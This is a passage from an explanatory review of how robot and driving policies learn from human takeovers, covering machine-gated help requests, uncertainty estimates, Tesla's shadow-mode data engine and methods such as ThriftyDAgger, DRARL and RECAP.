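|---|---|---|
| Little change in speed or direction | 143 (67%) | 324 (62%) |
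| Braking | 52 (24%) | 119 (23%) |
| Acceleration from low speed | 12 (6%) | 42 (8%) |
| Evasive manoeuvre | 7 (3%) | 25 (5%) |
| Swerve to the right | no such group | 14 (3%) |

Drivers in the Super Cruise braking group braked hard, with deceleration peaking at 4.85 m/s² on average. Many were probably just leaving the motorway, because in 42% of the cases with location data, the car reached a slip road or minor road within a minute. These cars got there an average of 14.5 seconds after the takeover, compared with 30.1 seconds in the calmest group. The evasive manoeuvres with Super Cruise began at an average of only 20 km/h, close behind other vehicles, so some may have been ordinary movements in slow traffic.

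### Stalled robots and poor corrections

Robot operators have fewer possible reasons to intervene than drivers, who may also take over to leave at an exit or reassure a passenger. RLIF assumes that people step in when the robot's current action is clearly worse than their own. *Q-OIL* tested this assumption with eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely. They supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned, giving 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps.

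The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value function *V*\* to estimate how close the robot was to success. They first compared the robot's actions with the reference policy's. The robot's actions were about equally good whether or not the person intervened. What differed was the robot's recent progress, measured over the last *k* steps as

*V*\*(*s*ₜ) − *V*\*(*s*ₜ₋ₖ).

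People tended to intervene after progress had levelled off or turned negative. The researchers built a simple model in which the probability of an intervention depends only on whether progress has fallen below a threshold. On data held out from fitting, it caught 61% of the steps with interventions, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. But only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were interventions, about twice the 8.4% that random guessing achieved. Stalled progress explains interventions better than single bad actions do, but it leaves most of their timing unexplained.

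This affects how far to trust experiments with simulated supervisors, including RLIF's. When the researchers changed the rule for when a simulated supervisor intervenes, the ranking of the learning methods changed. For example, HG-DAgger did better under the single-action rule. The progress rule produced the same ranking of six methods as the researchers' tests with four real people, though on only two tasks.

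The corrections were often poor. The researchers divided the estimated number of steps left to the goal after a person's action by the number left after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1 and worse ones score higher. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. In 30.1% of interventions, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. This may be partly because corrections tend to begin where the robot is already stuck. People may also have been following a different plan, such as grasping the object from the other side.

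*Q-OIL* therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to try, and relies on the task reward to establish whether it works. Each step of an intervention earns a small bonus *b* on top of the task reward *r*. The difficulty is that a value function would carry the bonus back to earlier steps, as it does RLIF's penalty. Suppose success is worth 1, *b* is 0.1, and each step of delay again takes off a tenth. The arm jams against a bin, and the operator steers it for five steps. The action that jammed the arm could then gain up to

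0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.37

in estimated value, just because help came afterwards. The robot would learn to get stuck.

To prevent this, the method trains two value functions. The first, *Q*_task, ignores the bonus and learns to match

*r* + γ*Q*_task(*s*′, *a*′),

where γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the example), *s*′ the next situation and *a*′ the policy's action there. The second, *Q*_opt, learns to match

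*r* + *b* + γ*Q*_task(*s*′, *a*′)

on intervention steps, and the same without *b* elsewhere. Because its estimate of the future comes from *Q*_task, the bonus makes the operator's five steps more attractive but adds nothing to the step that jammed the arm. The policy learns to choose actions that *Q*_opt rates highly, with a weak additional push to imitate the corrections. As the robot improves and people intervene less, bonus steps make up a smaller share of the data and their influence fades.

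In simulation, performance stayed stable as the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single value function, performance fell as the bonus grew, which is consistent with the bin example. *Q-OIL* also did best when real people supervised the simulated robot, while RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed.

The researchers then used the method to improve a pretrained VLA controlling a two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, but never succeeded after the same kind of training without the bonus. Training took 17 takeovers instead of 36. On a task of pouring coffee beans, the robot succeeded in seven of ten attempts instead of three. These are small tests, and the advantage depends on the corrections being imperfect. With a flawless simulated supervisor, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger was competitive.

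### Asking the driver

The obvious way to learn why drivers take over is to ask them. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm et al., 2024), an earlier Porsche study, had commuters drive a car that controlled its own speed but left the steering to them. After each takeover, the driver handed control back to the car and recorded a voice note describing what they had done, the situation, the reason and what they would have preferred.

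On one winding road, the system slowed for a bend and the driver pressed the accelerator. According to the voice note, the driver just wanted to go faster. An engineer with only the pedal signal might have suspected that the map had the wrong curve or speed limit. With the note, developers also know which way to adjust the policy for that driver.

The 17 drivers in the final dataset produced 3,335 annotations over 4,334 kilometres, or one every 1.3 kilometres. Personal preference was the most common reason. Drivers also took over in situations the system wasn't designed for, such as red lights, or to correct for faulty map or sensor data. The study's design probably increased the share of takeovers based on preference, because the researchers favoured rural routes and recruited Porsche employees who knew both the system and the road. But the drivers gave their own reasons, whereas researchers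 had to guess them in the naturalistic studies.

Thirteen of the 17 also said they were satisfied with the system outside the situations where they intervened. This gives some support to methods such as EIL, which treat leaving the policy alone as weak approval.

Voice notes work for a week with volunteers, although Schwager and colleagues excluded nine of their 26 participants, partly because of poor annotations. Tesla asks its customers for much less. According to Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026), version 14.3.2 of the software added a menu that appears after a takeover and offers four reasons: Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. Tesla replaced Other with Navigation a few days later, after owners complained. Around the start of May, it shrank the menu, which had covered the whole screen, and moved it into the existing voice-memo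 request.

Owners still had no way to dismiss the question. The Teslarati writer sometimes takes over to reverse into his parking space so he can charge the car, a manoeuvre the system didn't offer. He usually picks Preference, which wrongly implies that he was unhappy with the driving. Removing Other made this worse, since none of the remaining answers fits a driver who took over out of habit or because he had arrived.

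Some false answers do more damage than others. If Tesla uses Preference only to adjust driving style, a false answer of Preference adds a little noise. An owner who presses Critical because it is the nearest button could make a harmless stretch of driving look like a near-collision. A "no problem" option would probably prevent many of these errors with little downside. But even an honest answer of Critical records only what the driver feared. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of their interviewees' takeovers may have been unnecessary because the car might not have crashed. One user who had taken over to avoid a head-on collision thought the car would probably have corrected itself.

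### Inferring the reason from the traffic

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to infer the reason for a takeover without asking the driver. Their method assumes that a driving policy fails mainly when another road user does something it rarely met in training. If the other road users behaved as expected, the method classifies the takeover as casual and leaves it out of training.

To decide what counts as expected, the researchers train a prediction model on the traffic that the policy encountered while it was learning. For each pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle in the log, the model generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. The method fits a probability distribution to these positions and classes the movement as out of distribution if the road user's actual position has a probability below 0.01%. It then works back from the takeover to find each road user's first such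 movement and treats that as the start of the problem. In one case, the problem started when a pedestrian who should have given way sped up.

The policy then practises in a simulated version of the scene. In some runs the pedestrian speeds up as recorded, and in others an ordinary traffic model controls their movement. The variation is meant to teach the policy to handle the sudden move without stopping for every pedestrian.

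The researchers analysed 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou. In the CARLA simulator, they rebuilt 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across a junction and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle cuts in sharply. They trained on about 5% of the cases.

| Training | Crossing: passed | Crossing: collided | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the logs directly | 55% | 45% | 58% | 42% |
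| Random starting point for the problem | 49% | 12% | 50% | 35% |
| Starting point found by DRARL | 82% | 0% | 81% | 6% |

With random starting points, the policy avoided many collisions at the crossing by getting stuck, which it did in 39% of tests. Starting at the takeover brought almost no improvement, which is further evidence that developers need to look at the seconds before it. Another road user had caused the problem in these cases, so the results show that DRARL can find when the problem began, but they provide little evidence of how well it separates real errors from casual takeovers.

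Zhou and colleagues separately tested how often the method wrongly finds a policy-related cause. It correctly found none in 2,221 of 2,400 "casual" cases (92.5%) and in 568 of 600 cases (94.7%) where a simulated driver stopped for rubbish on the road that the perception system had missed. However, the casual cases were single frames of normal driving in which nobody had taken over. A real log contains many frames, and one surprising movement is enough for the method to attribute the takeover to the policy. If errors in different frames were independent, the method would avoid a false attribution in only 21% of ten-second logs with two frames a second (0.925²⁰). Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true figure is probably higher. Ignoring road users more than 20 metres away reduced the errors to seven in 2,400, which would raise the 21% to 94% under the same assumption.

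A more basic limitation is that DRARL looks for unusual traffic, which is not the same as bad driving by the policy. If the policy runs a red light while everyone else behaves normally, DRARL finds no reason for the takeover and discards it. If a cyclist does something odd and a nervous driver takes over from a policy that was already slowing, DRARL treats the takeover as a policy failure. The paper also doesn't give the share of policy errors that the method keeps, which developers would need to know before using it as a filter.

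### What a filter keeps and loses

Suppose a fleet records 1,000 takeovers, of which 300 mark a policy error. A filter keeps 270 of those 300 (90%) and wrongly keeps 140 of the other 700 (20%). Of the 410 takeovers that remain, 66% mark a policy error, up from 30% before filtering.

The result depends heavily on how common real errors are. If only 20 of the 1,000 takeovers mark an error, the same filter keeps 18 of them along with 196 others, so only 8% of the takeovers it keeps mark an error. A filter that works well on safety drivers' logs could work badly on customers' logs if customers take over more often for private reasons.

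Developers could both ask the driver and check the traffic. If the second filter has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the 410 takeovers shrink to 271, of which 243 (about 90%) are real errors. Together, the two filters discard 57 of the 300 errors the developers wanted to fix.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the training method. Imitating a driver who took over for private reasons does little harm, apart from perhaps an unwanted turn. A method based on penalties or preferences would count each of these takeovers against the policy. The first filter, used alone, lets through 140 of them, about one for every two real errors, so such methods need a stricter filter than imitation does.

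The discarded errors may also be similar to each other. If the filter works like DRARL, the 30 errors it discards could include most of the times the policy ran a red light in normal traffic. The retrained policy would then keep running red lights there, no matter how many of those takeovers the fleet recorded.

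## Cases picked out by the machine: requests for help and shadow mode

Filtering takeovers cannot find cases that no driver or operator reacted to. Developers want those cases too, and they want operators to do something other than watch robots all day. In one approach, the system chooses when to hand control to a person, based on a score it computes as it runs. Researchers call this machine-gated (or robot-gated) control, in contrast to HG-DAgger's human-gated control. Another approach is shadow mode, in which a person drives throughout while a model runs silently on the same sensor data, and triggers determine which recordings the vehicle saves.

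### Predicting disagreement

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, added a small second network to a driving policy. This "safety policy" predicts whether the driving policy's steering differs too much from the expert's, without consulting the expert. It learns from frames in which both steering angles are known. If π(*o*) is the policy's angle for camera image *o*, and *a*\* is the expert's, the frame counts as unsafe when

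(π(*o*) − *a*\*)² > τ.

On a steering scale from −1 to 1, Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, which allows a difference of 0.05. They chose this value so that about a fifth of the initial training frames would count as unsafe.

SafeDAgger follows DAgger's loop with two changes. The expert drives whenever the safety policy predicts a disagreement, and the expert labels only the frames that policy marks as unsafe. After each round, both networks train on the enlarged dataset.

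The tests used a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. Even before the first round, the cloned policy completed all its laps when it could hand over to the expert, which drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds, the SafeDAgger policy completed its laps without the expert. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of labelled frames.

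This measure of disagreement ignores braking. If the policy steers straight at a stopped van without slowing down and the expert brakes in a straight line, their steering matches, so the frame counts as safe. Developers could add braking to the formula, but a single threshold would still treat all situations alike. A steering difference of 0.05 might not matter on an empty road but might cause a crash beside a wall.

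A human driver also needs some warning. Zhang and Cho trained one version of the safety policy to predict disagreement a second ahead and reported similar results. At 15 metres per second, a one-second warning would give the driver 15 metres to look up, understand the situation and act.

### Doubt

A system can measure how familiar a situation is instead of predicting what an expert would do. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) builds the policy from an ensemble of separately trained networks, which tend to agree in situations like those in the training data and diverge elsewhere. The variance of their outputs is called "doubt", and Kelly and colleagues later used human takeovers to set a threshold for it.

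Suppose five networks each output a steering angle. In the middle of the lane they give 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, with a variance of 0.0002. Near the kerb, where there was no training data, they give −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The average is still small, at 0.06, but the variance is 0.058, almost 300 times as high.

In EnsembleDAgger, the policy keeps control only if

‖*ā* − *a*\*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

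where *ā* is the networks' average action, *a*\* the expert's action, σ² the variance, and τ and χ are thresholds. The first condition requires the expert's action at that moment, which a program can supply easily and a person can't. The doubt condition needs only the networks.

Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, setting the thresholds so that each let the policy act in the same share of states. The doubt condition kept the policy close to states in its training data. The disagreement condition also let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where its output matched the expert's by chance. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running task, the doubt condition produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training.

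The machine's uncertainty is a useful sign of danger only if unfamiliar situations are dangerous and familiar ones are safe. This is often roughly true, because experts stay away from dangerous situations. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that it fails at bottlenecks, where even the expert has to come close to failure. For example, every demonstration of fitting a pod into a coffee machine includes the moment when the pod meets the slot, so the situation is familiar, but a small error there ruins the attempt.

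### Novelty, risk and a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, added an estimate of risk to deal with such bottlenecks. They train a value function *Q*(*s*, *a*) to estimate the robot's chance of completing the task, discounted for the time it takes, and define risk as 1 − *Q*(*s*, *a*). The robot requests help if

novelty(*s*) > δ or risk(*s*, π(*s*)) > β,

where novelty is the ensemble's variance. A ring wedged against the side of a peg may have low novelty but high risk.

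The developers choose a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the method uses it to set the thresholds δ and β. With a 1% budget, each threshold is the value that only 1% of the states visited so far have exceeded. Control returns to the robot once its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median of past values. This condition is stricter than the one for requesting help, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

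The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. A person made the corrections with a keyboard. The table shows how well each trained policy did on its own. The numbers of human actions are averages over successful training episodes.

| Method | When the person takes control | Successes in 100 attempts | Human actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
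| Behaviour cloning | Never | 24 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement | 24 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger (SafeDAgger with longer interventions) | Predicted disagreement | 48 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | The person decides | 57 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | High variance | 49 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | Low chance of success | 49 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Either | 73 | 43.6 |

Hoque and colleagues argue that predicted disagreement is a poor measure of risk. A difference between the paths the robot and the person would take through empty space matters little, but a small difference matters a great deal as the gripper closes on the ring. SafeDAgger did no better than behaviour cloning, which fits this explanation.

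ThriftyDAgger's advantage over HG-DAgger is less clear, because ThriftyDAgger collected about twice as many human actions per episode. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, though, because the risk-only version also collected far more than HG-DAgger and did worse.

In another test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and decided when to step in. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though people intervened less often with ThriftyDAgger (7.9 times versus 10.6). Watching three robots at once is evidently difficult, so the case for machine gating becomes stronger as fleets grow.

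The budget's drawback is that the thresholds depend on the robot's own past scores, so a nearly perfect robot will still request help in roughly the riskiest 1% of its states, and a very poor one won't request help much more often.

### Few supervisors, many robots

If 100 cars each needed an expert driver 10.81% of the time, the rate in Zhang and Cho's traffic test, they would occupy almost 11 expert drivers on average. With only ten, some cars would have to wait, so the system would need a rule for which to help first.

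Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, give every robot a priority score at each time step. A person who has just started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time. Anyone who is free goes to the robot with the highest score that nobody is helping, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help. All the robots run the same policy, which learns from every correction. The researchers judge a scoring rule by its return on human effort,

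(*M*/*N*) × total reward / (1 + total human time),

where *M* is the number of people and *N* the number of robots.

Their preferred rule sends supervisors first to robots that are stuck and need a reset, then to those with high uncertainty, and then to those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training it skips stuck robots, because a reset does not improve the policy and a robot with a poor policy will soon get stuck again. With 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, this rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives.

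The supervisors in that test were trained policies. When two people supervised four real arms that were pushing blocks, the rule still performed better, but only slightly. The researchers attribute this partly to people choosing arbitrarily between equally good actions. If an operator sometimes pushes a block left and then up, and sometimes up and then left, networks trained on those examples may predict different first pushes. Uncertainty is then high even though the robot doesn't need help, because either push would work. A simulated supervisor that always makes the same choice doesn't create this problem.

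The method also assumes that people can instantly switch between robots and understand each new situation. *HELP* (2026), a system for training fleets of real robots, leaves the decision to people. A floor operator watches several robots and sends out the commands for resets and takeovers, and the system also relies on a specially trained teleoperator. Its developers think that having one person watch many robots makes it easier to notice weaknesses that recur across the fleet.

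### Why a confidently wrong policy doesn't ask

A car is again approaching a stopped van at 15 metres per second, and the training data consists of takeover logs in which every driver braked 15 metres from the van. In all the recordings, the car holds its speed at 45 metres, so all five networks in an ensemble learn to hold speed there, and their variance is close to zero. The policy is wrong, but the system doesn't request help, and adding more networks trained on the same logs wouldn't change that.

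An answer can have low variance and still be wrong, because variance shows only whether the training data determines the answer. A risk estimate could reveal the mistake, but only if its training data included enough failed runs. *VLAConf* (2026) notes that failure detectors trained on labelled outcomes need a varied set of failed runs, which can be scarce, expensive or unsafe to collect. Supervision makes the shortage worse, because people rescue the attempts that would have failed.

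*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes two cases from the driving simulator MetaDrive. In the first, the car in front suddenly turned right and the human supervisor judged an intervention necessary, but the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold. Later, when a better-trained policy was taking a bend correctly, the variance triggered a request for help that the supervisor considered unnecessary.

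Their alternative, AIM, uses earlier interventions to learn when a person would step in. It trains a function *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards −1 for the action the person took. It trains the function towards +1 for the policy's action in the same situation if the two actions differ by more than a set amount. A second loss spreads these values to the situations leading up to the intervention, so that the robot can request help before it makes a mistake. The robot requests help when *Q* exceeds a threshold. As the policy learns to act like the person, fewer of its actions count as different and the robot requests help less often, which ThriftyDAgger's fixed budget doesn't allow.

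Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in takeover cost and learning efficiency, all in simulation. AIM can detect a confident mistake if it resembles one that somebody has corrected before, but for a new kind of confident mistake it has no earlier correction to compare with.

Training five copies of a large vision-language-action (VLA) model is expensive, so researchers look for signs of trouble in a single model. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a good confidence score as one that matches the robot's success rate. For example, the robot should complete 95% of the attempts to which it assigns 95% confidence. Such a score would let developers choose the level of risk at which a person should take over.

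Trained estimates of uncertainty have had mixed results so far. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a trained uncertainty predictor gave a better balance between task success and requests for help than the entropy of the model's actions, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different actions. *CalVLA* (2026) trains the model's confidence on whether attempts succeeded. This distinguished failures from successes better than several untrained alternatives did, but average task success fell.

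*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested failure detectors on 500 runs of a VLA, 51 of which failed. One detector, based on rewording the instruction, judged each run from its first five planning steps. When its threshold was low enough to catch 80% of the failures, it also flagged 67.5% of the successful runs. If each flag triggered a request for help, there would be about 344 requests, of which 41 (12%) would be justified, compared with 10% of requests made at random.

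The same study shows how a detector can look much better than it is. Counting the planning steps in the whole run separated failures from successes almost perfectly, presumably because a failing robot keeps trying until time runs out. But that count is complete only when the run ends, which is too late to ask for help. The researchers couldn't use the common method of sampling several actions and comparing them, because this VLA always produces the same action from the same input, so the samples would have had zero variance however wrong the action was.

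Automatic detection can still be worthwhile. In *ARMADA*'s tests on real robot arms, the need for human help fell faster than with Sirius. But an arm can usually stop and wait for an operator, while a car that detects trouble at motorway speed has to keep driving until someone responds.

### Tesla's data engine

In shadow mode, the system can find the tested model's mistakes by comparing its output with what the driver did or what happened next, so the model doesn't have to detect them itself. If the model predicts that a car in the next lane will stay there and the car cuts in a second later, the prediction was wrong, however confident the model was.

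Tesla has used this approach for years. Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort*, written soon after Andrej Karpathy became the company's head of AI, describes capabilities running in the background and a rise in uploads from customers' cars. Its evidence came partly from a hacker who examined his own Tesla and from owners who noticed the uploads.

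Karpathy described the process in a 2021 talk. According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, Tesla's "data engine" repeats six steps:

1. Engineers send a model to the cars, where it runs silently.
2. They observe its predictions.
3. They adjust the triggers so that the cars collect useful new examples.
4. They turn wrong predictions into tests for later versions.
5. They add similar examples to the training set.
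6. They retrain the model and begin again.

The article suggests a possible future trigger, using the example of a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The silent model might detect traffic lights moving along a motorway at 90 km/h. Engineers could then write a trigger that saves a recording whenever the model detects a traffic light moving relative to the road. Cars across the fleet would send back recordings of other trucks with similar loads, the engineers would label them, and the next model would learn to recognise these loads.

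Tesla had 221 such triggers at the time, all written by hand. The dataset went through the shadow-mode loop seven times and grew to a million ten-second videos, which contained six billion labelled objects and took up 1.5 petabytes. The labels came from human annotators, the radar in older cars and large neural networks too slow to run in a vehicle.

These figures describe a vision system that Tesla was developing to replace radar. The system estimated the positions and speeds of objects, which have correct values that a radar or a larger network can often supply. The figures therefore show that Tesla could collect selected recordings on a large scale, but not that the same loop works as well for driving decisions, where several choices may be acceptable.

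A trigger must run on a computer that is already busy with other tasks. Electrek's *Tesla files patent for sourcing self-driving training data from its fleet* describes a Tesla patent application, with Karpathy as sole inventor, that proposes saving work by reusing the main neural network's computation. As that network processes the sensor data, a small trigger classifier takes an intermediate result from inside it and computes a score, which helps determine whether the car uploads the recording.

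The classifier works from shapes and objects that the main network's earlier layers have already extracted, so it doesn't have to interpret the raw image. Zhang and Cho's safety policy took its input from inside the driving network for much the same reason. But if the main network's earlier layers discard a detail because it never mattered in training, a classifier that reads only their output can't detect it. The application doesn't show how widely Tesla uses the method.

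By 2025, Tesla's cars were using a single network that turns camera video and other inputs directly into driving actions. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI, lists three ways of selecting its training data: explicit triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. Some of his examples are rare events from ordinary manual driving, which would not appear in a log of takeovers. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he again describes searching the fleet's data for unusual cases and adding them to a growing collection.

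These are a company's claims about its own system, and neither talk reports how often the triggers miss an event or fire without one. The descriptions of the loop also don't establish whether it improved the cars.

### A million flags for 900 events

Elluswamy wrote in a post that the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. At that rate, the fleet would take about 15 hours to generate a billion ten-second clips, or about 317 years of driving.

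Suppose 1,000 of those billion clips show the event developers want, such as the truck carrying traffic lights. A trigger that fires on 90% of the clips with the event flags 900 of them. If it also fires on 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 clips, it flags about a million more, so only about one flagged clip in 1,100 shows the event.

Although this trigger gives the right answer for 99.9% of clips, which is good by most standards, the event is so rare that false alarms still far outnumber real cases. If the flagged clips averaged about 1.5 gigabytes, like those in Tesla's 2021 dataset, they would fill 1.5 petabytes. One trigger would produce as much data in 15 hours as that whole dataset contained.

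Developers can run a second check on a company server, using a larger network than a car can run. If this network has the same error rates as the trigger and its mistakes are unrelated to the trigger's, it keeps 810 of the 900 events and reduces the million false alarms to 1,000. About 45% of the remaining 1,810 clips show the event, and people can sort through that many by hand. But the cars would still have to upload a million clips first, and the two networks' mistakes are probably related. For example, a truck carrying street lamps could fool both.

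A stricter trigger may be better. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the number of events it finds from 900 to 500, but reduces false alarms to one in 100,000 clips. The cars then upload about 10,500 clips, and one in 21 shows the event. Missing half of the 1,000 events hardly matters if another 1,000 occur within the next 15 hours. A robot deciding whether to request help can't disregard missed failures in this way, because each one may break something.

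The missed events aren't a random sample, however. A trigger built from examples of trucks in daylight will tend to miss trucks at night, and a higher threshold will make it miss more of them. The developers could collect thousands of clips and still have almost none from the conditions in which the model most needs them. (For events that occur once in many years of driving, waiting for more isn't a solution either.)

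Takeovers have an advantage here because the driver has already done most of the searching. Even in the previous section's least favourable example, 2% of takeovers marked a policy error, whereas only 0.0001% of the clips here contain the event.

### Letting software propose the search

Someone has to think of a situation before writing a trigger for it. Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, patented a method for finding categories of situations automatically. *Automatic slice discovery and slice tuning for data mining in autonomous systems* (Bien, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a slice as a collection of data with common characteristics. A machine-learning model identifies the attributes and thresholds that define a slice, then passes them to a "slice miner", which gathers matching training data.

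The method uses two models to find slices. One starts from a particular road event and the scene around it, and the other starts from data on the vehicle's performance. Suppose a car usually estimates pedestrians' speed accurately but does so poorly at night, in rain, for people more than 40 metres away. The second model might identify those three conditions as a slice, and the miner would collect more recordings that meet them, whether or not a driver had ever taken over there. The patent describes the method but is not evidence that it worked.

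A search of this kind can also find weaknesses that don't exist, leading developers to collect data to fix them. If software tests 1,000 combinations of conditions, and each has a 1% chance of looking bad by luck, about ten will look like weaknesses even if the policy has none.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, says its tool Meteor checks for this. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Meteor searches millions of hours of stored driving for failures and proposes an explanation for each. In the company's example, the driving system had failed to detect hazards on the road, and Meteor proposed that it underrates small, low objects that blend into the surface. Meteor then searches for other scenes that would support or contradict the explanation, and selects examples for training only if they support it. A companion tool, Genario, generates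 artificial versions of the scenes with different objects, weather and light.

Mobileye says Meteor looks for recurring failures and does not pursue "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they are very unlikely to happen again. This is sensible, because recurring failures can be tested and corrected, but it means the tool isn't meant to cover the rarest dangers. The company gives no figures for how many weaknesses Meteor has found or how much the retrained system improved.

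Meteor works on stored recordings, so it can search the same data again for something new. A trigger on a car can't do this for clips it didn't save. But Meteor can find only what Mobileye's vehicles have already uploaded, which depends on earlier decisions about what to keep.

### Disagreeing with the driver

A silent driving policy can disagree with the person at the wheel without being wrong. Elluswamy describes a large puddle on a two-way road, which a car can drive through or go round by briefly using the empty oncoming lane. If one driver goes through and the next goes round, a policy that always does the same thing will disagree with one of them. If a driver speeds for the whole journey, a policy that keeps to the limit will disagree throughout.

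A trigger that saves every large disagreement will therefore collect many differences in taste and some human errors, along with the policy's mistakes. Voluntary takeovers have a similar problem, but a driver who takes over has at least decided that the difference was worth acting on. The problem is worse in shadow mode because the driver doesn't know what the policy would have done and so hasn't judged it.

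Agreement between the policy and the driver is not conclusive either. Shadow mode has the same weakness as open-loop evaluation, because the person keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the policy's small steering errors never add up to a drift. Each error may also be too small to fire a trigger. Shadow mode measures the ε in the second section's bounds only in states the expert visits, not in those the policy's own errors would lead to.

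Other road users also respond to the human's driving. A policy running in shadow mode may plan to merge into a gap that the driver doesn't take, and the recording can't show whether the car behind would have made room.

Elluswamy also says that the open-loop performance of models trained on drivers' data "might look amazing" and still not carry over to how the car drives. To address this, Tesla uses a neural network that generates the video the cameras would record after each action, so that a policy can drive through an artificial continuation of a real scene. In his 2026 talk, he shows a case where an earlier version of the software passed close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night and the driver intervened. Tesla replayed the scene with newer software, which gave the pedestrian more room.

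This does let the policy's actions affect the situations it faces next. But the simulator also learned from the fleet's recordings. If few of those recordings show a car drifting towards a kerb, the generated video may be least reliable in the situations that shadow mode failed to test.

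## Measured results on robots

Robot researchers can test a retrained policy without a simulator by running it on the real task a hundred times and counting the successes. Since late 2025, several groups have done this with large VLAs on tasks that take minutes, such as folding laundry or brewing tea. Most of these systems learn from both human corrections and the robots' own attempts, so we can't tell from the success rates alone how much the corrections contributed.

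HIL-SERL (2025), which shares its lead author with RLIF, showed earlier that this mixture can work quickly. It starts from a few demonstrations, then trains a robot by reinforcement learning while a person steps in to correct it. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) credits this line of work with learning difficult manipulation tasks quickly on real robots, but notes that it trains a separate policy from scratch for each task. The systems below start from a pretrained VLA instead.

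### RECAP: a score for every action

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, and π\*0.6, a VLA trained with it. The model controls two arms 50 times a second. RECAP attaches a score to each action so that the model can train on every attempt, good or bad.

After each attempt, a person labels it a success or a failure. The robot receives −1 for every step it takes, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. A value function *V* learns to predict the remaining total from the camera images. When an attempt is going well, *V* is roughly minus the number of steps left. The score of an action, called its advantage, is

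*A* = *r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + *V*(*o*ₜ₊ₙ) − *V*(*o*ₜ),

where *r* is the reward at each step, *o* the observation, and *n* is 50 steps, or one second.

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts that 1,000 steps remain. If it predicts 900 one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot has made two seconds' progress in one. If an arm instead swings up and crumples the shirt during that second, the prediction might rise to 1,200, and the advantage would be −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250.

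RECAP then turns the score into a text label, "Advantage: positive" for actions above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. The developers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions given their labels, and when the robot works, the policy's input always includes the positive label. Bad actions can therefore stay in the training data without the robot repeating them, whereas Sirius could only give them a low weight.

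Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. This follows the usual DAgger assumption that the expert is right, which *Q-OIL*'s results give some reason to doubt. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour.

When a person rescues a robot's attempt, the part before the correction can also enter the training data. If the attempt then succeeds, the data will contain a jammed gripper soon followed by success, and the value function could underestimate how bad a jam is when nobody is there to help.

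### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, which is the number of successful attempts per hour. The table compares the final policies with versions fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. The attempt counts come partly from Amin and colleagues' November 2025 preprint.

| Task | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
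| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up by 50% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
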